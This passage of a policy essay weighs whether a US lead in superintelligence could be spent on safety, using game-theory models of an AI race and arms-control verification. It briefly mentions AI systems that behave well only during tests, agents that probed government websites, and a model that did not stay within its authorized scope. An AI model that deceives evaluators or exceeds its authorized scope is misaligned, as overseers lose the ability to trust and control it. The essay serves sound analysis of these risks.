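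The earlier example, in which a rival attacked once it put its chance of subjection above one in six, shows when the dilemma holds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that China's leaders put that chance at 10 percent at the present gap of six and a half months, 20 percent at a year and 50 percent at two years. They would tolerate the present gap but attack at either of the larger ones. If safety work needs six months, the United States has just enough time to do it without provoking a war. If it needs a year, any lead long enough for the work would also provoke an attack.

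The advocates' best hope is a lead long enough for safety but short enough for a rival to tolerate. Such a lead may exist, and Katzke and Futerman do not consider it. But their first premise, that ASI brings a sudden and decisive leap in power, leaves little room for it. If they are right, a country six months behind loses as surely as one two years behind, and it may be just as desperate.

The plan works much better if China's leaders do not believe in ASI. If they never put the chance of subjection above 10 percent, the United States could build a two-year lead, spend half of it on safety and face no attack. Astral Codex Ten claims that Chinese leaders are skeptical and can therefore accept being a year or two behind. But an advocate who relies on this claim gives up the second premise.

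A visible pause could itself calm a rival, because the gap shrinks while the leader waits. But Amodei's argument about bacteria implies that safety research is most useful late, when models are close to the dangerous ones. A pause may not reassure the rival at that stage, because the rival has most to fear then and may not be able to tell a laboratory that has paused for safety from one that is training its last model in secret.

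### Whether the leader would spend its lead

A lead makes nobody safer unless its owner uses it. Several pauses in 2026 give some evidence on whether companies would. In August, OpenAI said in "Path to Astra" that it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and had kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in "Improving our alignment and security efforts" that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after agents probed government websites, and would resume only when confident in added safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had not reliably stayed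 within its authorized scope in internal tests.

The companies gave something up by making these decisions, which no law required. The decisions are evidence against the simple view that competitors never stop. But the August pauses lasted weeks, while the plan needs 6 to 24 months, and they followed accidents or bad test results that were hard to ignore. An ASI that had learned to behave well during tests might give no such warning.

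Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is currently winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. A company in front can gain from a rule that slows everyone. That doesn't make the rule wrong, but it is a reason to want someone else to set it.

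No single company can use the national lead to slow down on its own. If Anthropic stopped for six months, OpenAI might soon pass it, and the American lead over China would barely change. The companies would have to slow down together, which is Amodei's second step. The idea has support in the industry. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk also welcomed Amodei's essay, though Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the full plan.

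The government refused. Trump called warnings of an AI threat a "sick conspiracy" and said only China was happy about it. House Speaker Mike Johnson said rushing rules into law would lose the race. Senator Ted Cruz told an interviewer that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. These politicians believe the United States is ahead and want to protect its lead. The more a government fears its rival, the more it wants a lead and the less willing it will be to use up that lead.

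The original Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Its scientists had feared a German bomb, but in late 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near building one. The work did not slow down, and Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined because of the German threat, left. The United States was still fighting Japan, so it had another use for the weapon. A country with a long lead in AI would also find other uses for its lead.

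### The case that going faster is more stable

In her volume with colleagues, Sarah Kreps defends speed for a different reason. She starts from the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis analyzed in a 1978 article. When a state arms to protect itself, its neighbors cannot be sure that its aims are only defensive, so they arm too. She blames this uncertainty for the repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1962. AI makes the problem worse, because satellite images can show how many missiles a state has but not its progress in code, data and private computers.

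A faster and more open transition would therefore shorten the wait for AGI, which Kreps considers the most dangerous time. AGI could then help governments avoid war, for example by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade or where sanctions might lead. She doubts that the United Nations could run such a system, so she suggests that governments and companies build their own and agree on common ways to test them. Rivals might then at least share a forecast of a move's consequences.

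Her argument supports a race less than it appears to. She assumes that governments can see each other's test results and the scale of their training runs, and she admits that a state that discloses its progress may lose out to one that does not. Advocates of a long lead want strong secrecy, because openness helps China catch up. She also welcomes American support for openly published models, which would give away part of the lead.

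Kreps and Amodei also give conflicting advice, because a leader that slows down for a year or two to study safety prolongs the uncertain period unless it lets its rivals see what it is doing. Kreps expects full AGI to be 15 to 30 years away, and a dangerous wait of that length would be worth shortening. Brundage expects computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If Brundage is closer to the truth, the wait is already much shorter and hurrying would reduce it only a little.

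The larger difference is that Kreps wants states to treat AGI as shared infrastructure, "rather than as a secret weapon for whoever gets there first". If AGI were a decisive weapon, better information would not necessarily keep the peace, because a rival that knew exactly how close the leader was would also know when to strike.

### Whether rivals would believe an offer

Aschenbrenner would have the United States make its offer to China once an American victory was clearly near. China would then have the most reason to doubt the offer, because the United States would soon be able to break its word without punishment. The offer is meant to prevent a last-minute attack, but it would come when China was most tempted to attack.

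The United States tried to bargain from a nuclear monopoly in 1946, when its envoy Bernard Baruch offered to hand atomic energy to an international authority and give up American bombs once controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused. Each side's proposed order would have left the other exposed in the meantime. An ASI settlement would have the same problem. The Soviet Union caught up in four years, but a rival facing a decisive weapon could not expect to do so.

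Written guarantees have a mixed record too. In 1994, Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014 when it seized Crimea. Chinese officials considering an American promise of noninterference would know that history. They would also have heard Trump say that whoever wins AI wins, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent say, as quoted in The New Indian Express, that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead.

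Sharing the benefits is easier than delivering a guarantee, since the United States could start providing medicines or AI services at once. But if we accept the premise that states put survival first, cheap medicine does not make up for losing a nuclear deterrent. Sharing can also spread the dangerous part of a technology. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. If ASI is useful but not decisive, an offer to share its benefits becomes more attractive to China, which would still have its missiles if Washington broke its word.

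An offer would be more believable if the leader first gave up something it could not take back. It might let China keep pace in defensive systems, or give Chinese officials real power to halt the project. Either step would shorten the lead or weaken the leader's control over it. So the terms a rival could trust are mostly those that remove the leader's bargaining power, and a country willing to offer them could do so before winning the race.

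Smaller agreements need much less trust. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told CBS News that a coordinated slowdown might be the wrong way to approach China. She suggested sharing good practice in cybersecurity, cooperating to keep AI from terrorists, and holding technical talks between lower-level officials. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The two governments agreed on it when the measured American lead was about half a year, and it placed no limit on how fast either country could develop AI.

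## Whether restraint is rational: the game theory

Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States and China would each rather hold back than race if the other held back too. They do not ask either country to stop alone. In their view, advocates of racing wrongly assume that a country always does better by cheating. Game theory helps make this disagreement precise, but which side is right depends on numbers that nobody can measure.

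### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

Suppose that two states each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hold back from building ASI or to race. Each state can end up in one of four positions, which game theorists usually label with letters:

- *R*, if both restrain themselves;
- *T*, if it races alone;
- *P*, if both race;
- *S*, if it restrains itself while the other races.

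Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950. The name comes from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both stay silent than if both betray. An ASI race with this structure might have the following payoffs, with the American payoff listed first.

| | China restrains itself | China races |
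|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains itself** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **United States races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

*A prisoner's dilemma*

If China holds back, the United States gets 12 by racing and 10 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The United States therefore races in either case, and so does China. Each ends up with 1, when each would have had 10 if both had held back. A promise to hold back would not help, because each side would gain by breaking it even if it were sure the other would keep its word.

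The trust dilemma differs only in the payoff for racing alone, which is now lower than the payoff for mutual restraint.

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains itself** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

*A trust dilemma*

The United States now does best to hold back if China holds back, and to race if China races. The game has two Nash equilibria, which are outcomes where neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Both states hold back in one and race in the other. The game's other name, the stag hunt, comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. A hunter who doubts that the others will cooperate goes after a hare, although everyone prefers the stag.

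Katzke and Futerman think an ASI race has this second structure, and they cite Robert Jervis's 1978 article on the security dilemma for the idea. They argue that even a state racing alone could bring about war, an uncontrolled ASI or the end of democracy, so a state would prefer not to cheat even if it could do so freely.

### The order of the numbers in the 2024 paper

The trust dilemma above uses Katzke and Futerman's numbers, with two pairs reversed. Their paper prints 2, 0 where the row player restrains itself and the column player races, and 0, 2 where the roles are swapped. The first number in each pair is usually the row player's payoff, so the printed pairs would give 2 to the state that restrains itself and 0 to the one that races. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* follows that convention in its version of the stag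 hunt, which gives the lone cooperator 0 and the lone defector 2.

Katzke and Futerman write that if one state races, the other does better to race too. Their payoff table fits this claim if it lists the column player's payoff first, as it seems to. Read in the usual order, with the row player's payoff first, the table would give a state 2 for restraining itself while its rival races and 1 for racing too. Restraint would then be best whatever the rival did, and neither state would need to trust the other.

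The slip does not affect Katzke and Futerman's argument, but the table as printed implies that the United States should stop alone, which they do not claim.

### How confident a state must be

In a trust dilemma, a state's best choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to hold back. Call that probability *p*. A state that restrains itself expects *p* × *R* + (1 − *p*) × *S*. If it races, it expects *p* × *T* + (1 − *p*) × *P*. Restraint is better when *p* is greater than

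(*P* − *S*) / ((*R* − *T*) + (*P* − *S*)).

The numerator is what a state loses if it holds back while its rival races. The term *R* − *T* is what it loses by racing when its rival would have held back. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, the result is 1 / (8 + 1), or one in nine, so a state would hold back even if it thought there was an 88 percent chance that its rival was racing.

Raising only the payoff for racing alone changes this a great deal.

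| Payoff for racing alone (*T*) | Confidence needed that the rival will hold back |
|---|---|
| 2 (Katzke and Futerman's number) | 11% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 9.9 | 91% |
| More than 10 | No confidence is enough |

Katzke and Futerman say that the required confidence falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens, and that monitoring "could be far from perfect" because the gap is so wide. That is right if the other payoffs stay fixed, but in the table the gap is 9 in every row while the required confidence runs from 11 percent to near certainty. They also say their analysis holds even if states prefer mutual restraint only mildly. At 9.9 the game would still be a trust dilemma, but two wary governments would almost certainly race.

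The argument therefore depends on how bad it is to race alone. A lone racer still risks war, because a state that has held back and sees its rival close to ASI has the strongest motive to attack. It also still faces the difficulty of controlling an ASI and the danger to democracy. But the recklessness that comes from competition mostly affects *P*, because a state whose rival has really stopped can take its time, test its systems and spend more on control. An advocate of racing can therefore accept that a close race would be disastrous and still find racing alone attractive. In a trust dilemma, making *P* worse lowers how confident a state must be that its rival will hold back, but it cannot turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, which requires *T* to be below *R*.

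Katzke and Futerman also consider whether a state could commit itself to restraint. A government that publicly promises not to build ASI loses credibility if it breaks its word, which lowers its payoff from racing. They doubt that any realistic promise could outweigh a threat to a state's survival, so they rely on monitoring, which changes what each side expects of the other but not the payoffs.

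They go further and suggest that showing each other they were reliably rational would be enough for two states to trust each other, since neither would have a reason to cheat. But rationality isn't enough, because racing is also an equilibrium of their game. A rational state races if it expects its rival to race, and it may expect that because it thinks the rival expects the same of it. Both states can then race even though each would prefer that neither did.

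### When a rational state would race

In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States is on the verge of building ASI, with a 10 percent chance of losing control of it and endangering human survival. If the United States holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China builds ASI, which would lead to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. The United States considers these outcomes equally bad, so it takes the smaller risk and builds the ASI. Katzke and Futerman use the example to show that a government can rationally endanger all of humanity to protect itself.

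The example leaves out the danger of war. Suppose that an American project provokes a preemptive war with probability *w*, that war is as bad as the other disasters, and that an American ASI would remove the Chinese risk. If the United States builds ASI, it avoids disaster with probability (1 − *w*) × 0.9. If it holds back, it avoids disaster with probability 0.8. Holding back is better when *w* is greater than 1 − 0.8/0.9, or about 11 percent. (It is a coincidence that this is also one in nine.)

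An 11 percent chance of a war that bad is a high threshold. Burdette and Demelash judged preventive war over AGI unlikely in absolute terms, though the governments they considered might not believe in AGI at all. A cyberattack that delayed an American project would not be a disaster on this scale, so it would hardly affect the calculation.

Lowering the chance that China builds ASI would change the result, just as raising the risk of war would. If an agreement cut that chance from 20 percent to below 10 percent, the United States would hold back even with no risk of war. It would then have to be more than 90 percent sure that China would not build ASI. Katzke and Futerman's two illustrations thus imply very different levels of trust, 11 percent in the payoff table and 90 percent in the example.

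The table shows payoffs for the United States, with every disaster counted as 0 and both mutual restraint and a safe American victory counted as 1. The figures are invented, apart from the 10 percent chance of losing control. The United States gets 0 if it holds back and China races.

| Assumption | *T* | *P* | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States certain to win any race; no war | 0.90 | 0.90 | 90% |
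| Even race if both compete; no war | 0.90 | 0.45 | 82% |
| Even race; 20% chance of war whenever the United States races | 0.72 | 0.36 | 56% |
| The same, but a 30% chance of losing control if both compete | 0.72 | 0.28 | 50% |

Adding the dangers lowers the required confidence, as Katzke and Futerman expect, but even in the last row it is far higher than their payoff table implies. This is mainly because racing alone is worth 2 out of 10 in their table and more than 7 out of 10 here. The United States would value racing alone at 2 out of 10 only if it thought that doing so had an 80 percent chance of ending in disaster.

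The table also assumes that dominance is worth no more than safety. If a safe victory is worth 1.3, racing alone without a risk of war is worth 1.17, which is more than mutual restraint, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. With a 20 percent chance of war, it is a trust dilemma again, but the United States then needs to be 88 percent sure that China will show restraint.

Treating defeat as equal to extinction, by contrast, makes racing look better than many people would think it is. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who considered the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere and said it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. If China's ASI in their example also had a 10 percent chance of escaping control, holding back would leave a 2 percent chance of an uncontrolled ASI and an 18 percent chance of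 defeat, while racing would carry a 10 percent chance of an uncontrolled ASI. The United States should then hold back if it thinks an uncontrolled ASI is more than 2.25 times as bad as defeat. Katzke and Futerman set aside the view that extinction is worse than defeat because they want an argument that a purely self-interested state would accept.

### RAND's inequality

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a more conditional conclusion than the title suggests. In their model, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. One of them is certain to build AGI first and get a payoff of *A*, while the other gets *B* from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the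 baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, *x*. If either accelerates, each country's payoff falls by *c* to reflect the added danger of misuse, uncontrolled AGI or war.

Accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if that gain is larger than *c*, and a coordination game with the same two equilibria as the trust dilemma if it is smaller. With invented values of 100 for *A*, 20 for *B* and 0.25 for *x*, the gain is 20.

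| | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| One country accelerates alone | 70 | 50 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| One country keeps to the baseline alone | 30 | 10 |
| Result | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination game |

In the coordination game, restraint is rational for a country if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is at least the gain from accelerating divided by the shared cost. Here that is 20/30, or two-thirds. If the shared cost rose to 200, a one-in-ten chance would be enough.

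Katzke and Futerman's first premise affects both sides of RAND's inequality. A decisive weapon makes losing the race much worse, which widens the gap between *A* and *B* and pushes the game toward a prisoner's dilemma. It also makes war and loss of control more dangerous, which raises *c*. Katzke and Futerman believe *c* grows more than the gap does, but the premise alone does not establish this.

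The two models also define restraint differently. In RAND's model, AGI arrives even if both countries are careful, and one of them still comes second. In Katzke and Futerman's, restraint means that nobody has ASI and both nuclear deterrents survive. A state that fears coming second values that outcome more, so cooperation is easier to reach in their game.

Abraham and colleagues also let the game run for many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, both countries earn something from ordinary progress. Each can then threaten to rush for good if the other rushes once. In the prisoner's dilemma above, with the shared cost at 10, suppose that for each year without AGI a country gets 2 if both go slowly, 1 if both rush, and 4 if it rushes alone.

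- If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, a country expects 78 by continuing to cooperate and about 64 by cheating.
- If the chance is 50 percent, it expects 62 by cooperating and 62.5 by cheating.

Two countries that would cheat in a single round may cooperate while AGI seems far off, because each can punish the other's cheating later. Cooperation weakens as AGI gets closer and less time remains for punishment, which is also when an agreement would matter most. Punishment also depends on each country noticing when the other cheats.

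### Why shared ruin might not deter anyone

David Tan, a finance researcher, reaches a much gloomier conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026). Tan models two countries that could deploy AGI at any time. The first to deploy wins the prize if the system is safe. If it is unsafe, the ruin harms both countries equally.

A country deciding whether to go first compares its payoff from doing so with its payoff if its rival goes first. Both payoffs include the expected loss from ruin, so it cancels out. Tan calls the range of conditions in which countries deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region", and finds that this range widens as the possible ruin gets worse.

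The first three columns of figures below apply Tan's formulas to a prize of 100, a deployment cost of 10 and an even chance that the system is safe. The last column adds a case Tan's comparison omits, in which neither country deploys and both get 0. It assumes that if both rush, each has an even chance of being first.

| Cost of ruin to each country | Deploy first | Let the rival deploy | Advantage of going first | Confidence needed to hold back |
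|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 | No confidence is enough |
| 200 | −60 | −100 | 40 | 25% |
| 400 | −160 | −200 | 40 | 11% |

The advantage of going first is 40 in every row, which is Tan's result. But if the rival might hold back, worse ruin makes restraint easier, because a country that deploys needlessly has more to lose. Ruin cancels out only when a country is sure that, if it holds back, its rival will deploy.

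Tan makes that assumption deliberately. He says Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas he describes a race already under way, in which each country takes the other's acceleration for granted. Katzke and Futerman agree that a state should race against a rival that is certain to race, so they disagree with Tan on the factual question of whether the race has gone so far that neither side can expect the other to stop. The public evidence that China is racing to ASI is weak, which counts against applying Tan's assumption to governments today. The assumption better fits a late stage of a race, when each side can see that the other is nearly finished.

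Tan doubts that voluntary agreements to pause would work, because they do not change the payoffs. That would be a strong objection in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a trust dilemma an agreement can work by changing what each side expects the other to do.

Tan prefers remedies that change the payoffs. A penalty that falls only on the first country does not cancel out, so a regulator could require a deposit that a country forfeits if it deploys AGI without independent safety certification. To fully remove the problem, the deposit would have to be twice the loss from ruin, which Tan admits nobody could pay, though a smaller one would still help. The danger of preemption that Katzke and Futerman describe works similarly if a rival attacks only the country that races, so it could restrain a race that the fear of shared ruin would not.

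Another remedy is to guarantee the loser part of the prize. With a cost of ruin of 200, giving the loser about 48 percent would be enough to make both countries wait as long as society as a whole would want. That is nearly an equal split, and much more than the loser would get from cheap access to American medicines or AI services.

Tan also shows how good intentions could make matters worse. If a country believes that its own AGI would be safe 60 percent of the time and its rival's only 40 percent, and it counts ruin as a loss of 200, going first has an extra benefit of 40 because it lowers the chance of ruin by 20 percentage points. The countries most afraid of catastrophe then have the strongest reason to hurry, if they trust themselves more than their rivals. American developers commonly believe that their own AGI would be safer than a rival's, and two countries can believe this about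 each other at the same time.

### A model in which self-interest favors a moratorium

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) answer critics who say halting ASI development is against every state's interest. One critic, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, warned that an American moratorium would give China a huge advantage.

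In this model, each of two states either pauses for maximum safety or races with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. A safe victory is worth 1, and a safe defeat is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. Catastrophe gives both states a payoff of −*C*, where *C* can be greater than 1. Racing against a rival that has paused improves a state's chance of winning, more so when both sides are confident that ASI is possible.

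Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations, which they call worlds:

- in Preemption, both states race;
- in Trust, both would pause if each expected the other to, as in the trust dilemma;
- in Safe Harmony, both pause;
- in Subversion, the state in front pauses and the one behind races.

The next table applies their formulas to two evenly matched states. In their notation, σ is the level of technological uncertainty.

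| Assumption | Both race if *C* is below | Trust dilemma if *C* is between | Both pause if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything; little uncertainty about ASI (σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 1.6 and 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes everything; more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.8 and 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize; little uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 0.8 and 5.9 | 5.9 |

Governments are therefore more likely to show restraint if they doubt that ASI is possible or expect to gain less from winning. If a government becomes both more certain that ASI is close and more convinced that the winner will dominate the loser, it will pause only if it fears catastrophe much more.

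Suppose the United States has a lead, so that it would win 88 percent of the time if both states chose the same policy, and suppose σ is 0.1 and *C* is 2. The United States then does better to pause even if China races. China would win only 12 percent of the time if both paused, but about 38 percent if it raced while the United States paused, so it races. This is a problem for the plan to use an American lead to slow down for safety, because the same lead gives China a reason to speed up.

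Katzke and Futerman assume that an uncontrolled ASI and defeat are equally bad. In the model, this means setting *C* at 0 instead of giving catastrophe a higher cost. With evenly matched states and little uncertainty, the payoffs are then about 0.70 for racing alone, 0.50 for mutual restraint, 0.43 for mutual racing and 0.18 for restraint alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the opposite of Katzke and Futerman's result.

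This is because a pause in this model does not prevent ASI. Both states work on safety, and one of them eventually wins, so each still has an even chance of defeat. If restraint meant that nobody built ASI and both states stayed safe, it would be worth 1 to each. Racing alone would still be worth only 0.70, so the game would be a trust dilemma even with *C* at 0. The model also leaves out war, which would make racing even less attractive.

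Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited but growing, because people increasingly fear losing control of ASI. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, the declaration 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that November, and polls of Americans. They also cite President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety, but Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. Since their model depends on what governments believe, public alarm makes a moratorium more likely only if it influences the people who decide.

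### Sabotage and repeated play

The models above let states choose only how fast to go. Root, whose RAND study found that mutual sabotage is the equilibrium, starts with a single-round prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the highest economic growth. Sudden "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and preemptive strikes each make the competition worse. Only shared dangers that build up over time can make cooperation worthwhile.

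Repeated play worsens the rivalry in Root's study but can sustain cooperation in the model by Abraham and colleagues. The results probably differ because Abraham and colleagues assume that two patient countries earn more each year by going slowly, whereas the rivals in Root's opening game each gain by damaging the other. Which result better fits the United States and China depends partly on whether they value or resent each other's growth.

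Root's result on preemptive strikes also raises a question about Katzke and Futerman's game, in which no state can choose to attack. The game includes the danger of war in the payoff for racing, where it acts as a deterrent. But if states can choose to attack, a state may build faster to finish before it is attacked, or strike first because it fears a strike. The threat of attack then makes restraint less secure as well as making racing less attractive.

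| Model | What restraint means | Assumption that drives the result |
|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | Nobody builds ASI | Racing alone is far worse than mutual restraint |
| Abraham and colleagues | Slower AGI, which one country still builds first | The shared cost may be larger or smaller than the gain from speed |
| Tan | Letting the rival deploy first | The rival will certainly deploy |
| Roussel and colleagues | A pause, after which one state wins safely | Catastrophe can be much worse than defeat |
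| Root | Not sabotaging the rival | Harming the rival pays until shared dangers grow |

These models show which beliefs would make restraint rational, but they are not evidence about what American or Chinese leaders believe. A government that thinks an agreement would prevent ASI has a much better reason to sign than one that thinks it would only delay someone winning the race.

### Whose interests the payoffs describe

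Some readers of *The Manhattan Trap* have objected that its game mixes the interests of citizens with those of states. Mutual restraint may be best for the citizens of both countries, while each state may do best by racing while its rival holds back. If governments put the state's interests first, they could be in a prisoner's dilemma even though their citizens are in a trust dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman have a good answer for two of their three dangers. A nuclear war or an uncontrolled ASI could destroy the state along with its citizens, so even a government that cared only about its own survival would fear both. Their answer is weaker for the concentration of power, because citizens would lose their democracy but the officials who controlled the ASI would gain more power than any government has ever had. In the earlier calculation with a 20 percent chance of war, racing alone was worth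 0.72 to the United States as a whole. If the officials in charge valued a safe victory at 1.5, racing alone would be worth 1.08 to them, more than mutual restraint, so they would race against the voters' wishes.

Companies and elections can also pull a government away from the national interest. A developer that expects enormous profits from coming first may lobby against restraint, and its shareholders bear only a small part of the danger. Roussel and colleagues note that American presidents face an election every four years, which rewards decisions that bring quick benefits. A president who agreed to stop would immediately face complaints about lost growth, while no one would see the disaster the agreement prevented.

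Elections could also push governments away from racing. A poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, found that 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop it until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. If that view decided votes, an American government would have a reason not to race even when its officials were tempted to.

Katzke and Futerman's table gives both countries the same payoffs, although Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections and the danger to democracy gives them no reason to hold back. Beijing's payoff for racing alone may therefore be higher than Washington's, so it may need more confidence before it stops. But a Chinese leader would have to hand the project to engineers, generals and security officials. Any of them who gained control of a decisive weapon could remove him, so even a ruler who cared nothing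 for democracy could fear an ASI in his own country.

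## Whether a ban on superintelligence could be verified

An agreement not to build ASI protects a state only if that state can tell whether its rival is complying. Katzke and Futerman propose such an agreement as the alternative to racing. They would limit it to projects that develop the most advanced general-purpose systems, because they think a treaty on all AI would fail. Military drones, AI for cyberwarfare and AI that could design biological weapons might need separate agreements.

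### Why arms control is rare

Countries in an arms race would rather spend the money on something else, yet they seldom agree to stop. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman attribute this to the difficulty of monitoring in "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020), which Katzke and Futerman use as their starting point. They argue that a state will not give up a weapon unless it can check that its rival has done the same, but thorough checks can expose secrets that would help the inspecting side in a war. An inspector who confirms that a base has no banned missiles may also learn which other missiles it has.

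Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. A treaty is possible only if some level of inspection is thorough enough to assure each side that the other isn't cheating, yet limited enough not to endanger either. If inspections are too intrusive, each side would rather pay for the arms race.

The fear that inspections of data centers would expose a government's secrets has some basis. After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for banned weapons, and in 1999 American newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the mission to eavesdrop on Iraq's military.

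Some technologies make the trade-off easier than others. In a 2023 article, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe proposed two tests for technologies that have both military and civilian uses:

- *distinguishability*, or how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones;
- *integration*, or how widely a country's armed forces and economy use the technology.

How much inspectors need to see depends on distinguishability, meaning how easily a technology's military uses can be told apart from its civilian ones. Warships look different from cargo ships even at a distance, so inspectors can count a navy without boarding it. An inspection can also expose unrelated military secrets, and this risk grows with integration, meaning how widely the technology is used in both military and civilian life. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors have to enter enrichment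 plants, but they learn little there about the country's aircraft or tanks. States have therefore accepted visits from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The hardest technologies to control are those that look the same in military and civilian use and are widespread in both.

### Why ASI might be easier to control than other AI

Katzke and Futerman agree that AI in general fails both tests. The same model can plan deliveries or air strikes, and armies and companies will both use AI widely. They argue that ASI is different. With current methods, an ASI project would need the largest data centers, filled with AI chips that outsiders can identify, so it should stand out from ordinary civilian work. Nobody has built ASI, so no economy or army depends on it yet.

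Katzke and Futerman also think states could protect most of their secrets with fairly minor precautions, such as keeping the computers that train ASI away from those that run AI for the military. Foreign satellites can already see a huge data center being built, so monitoring its construction reveals nothing new. Where inspections would expose something sensitive, they expect states to accept a fairly high risk because avoiding the race is worth so much.

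They would combine several methods so that one might catch what another misses. The table lists these methods and the main gap in each.

| Method | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and other intelligence | New data centers and power lines | What the computers inside are doing |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and broken rules | Projects with few, loyal or frightened staff |
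| Outside auditors | Training plans, test results and use of computers | Sites that nobody declared |
| Controls built into chips | How much work a chip has done, or whether it has permission to run | Older chips, and chips that a state makes for itself |

Whistleblowing would probably work better in the United States than in China, where the state controls the press and punishes leaks severely. An agreement that relied on whistleblowers would therefore reassure China more than the United States.

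*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still outlines workable ways to verify some agreements. Some of these methods use privacy-preserving computation. In one version, the operator of a data center records a coded fingerprint of each piece of work its chips do. Inspectors choose some pieces at random, and a computer that both sides trust runs them again. It tells the inspectors only whether the work matches the record and stays within the agreed limits, so they never see the model or the data.

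Even light checks of this kind could catch a large violation. If a forbidden training run consisted of 500 pieces of work and inspectors reran a random 1 percent of all pieces, they would have about a 99 percent chance of picking at least one from the forbidden run. But the method covers only computers the inspectors know about, and it fails if the operator can falsify the record.

### Vaynman and Volpe's different verdict

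Katzke and Futerman took their two tests from Vaynman and Volpe, who have since applied them to AI. In their chapter for the 2025 volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian uses are so alike and so entangled that states cannot verify a limit without exposing secrets. They think effective checks on today's large general models would probably require developers to disclose their algorithms, training data and plans for using the models. They extend their analysis to AGI and call proposals for an "IAEA for AI" "fundamentally flawed." Katzke and Futerman suggested an agency of that kind in their 2025 article.

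This does not refute the 2024 paper, because Vaynman and Volpe reject its first premise. They expect the major powers to reach each milestone at about the same time, with no lead long enough to reshape the world. They treat AI as a technology that improves weapons, as the internal combustion engine did, and urge governments to stop thinking of it as a "superweapon." If they are right, a ban on ASI would bring much smaller benefits, and few states would accept intrusive inspections to get them.

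Katzke and Futerman argue that if ASI would be a decisive weapon, a ban is worth much more, so states might tolerate inspections that they would otherwise refuse. They don't mention that a decisive weapon also increases the reward for cheating, so a state may need to be more confident that its rival is complying. It is unclear whether states would accept enough additional inspection to provide that confidence.

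Vaynman and Volpe's chapter also exposes a weakness in the claim that ASI is not integrated. Inspectors would examine the laboratories, chips and engineers that might produce ASI, and those already serve the rest of the economy. The claim is true of ASI itself, as it is of any weapon that does not exist yet.

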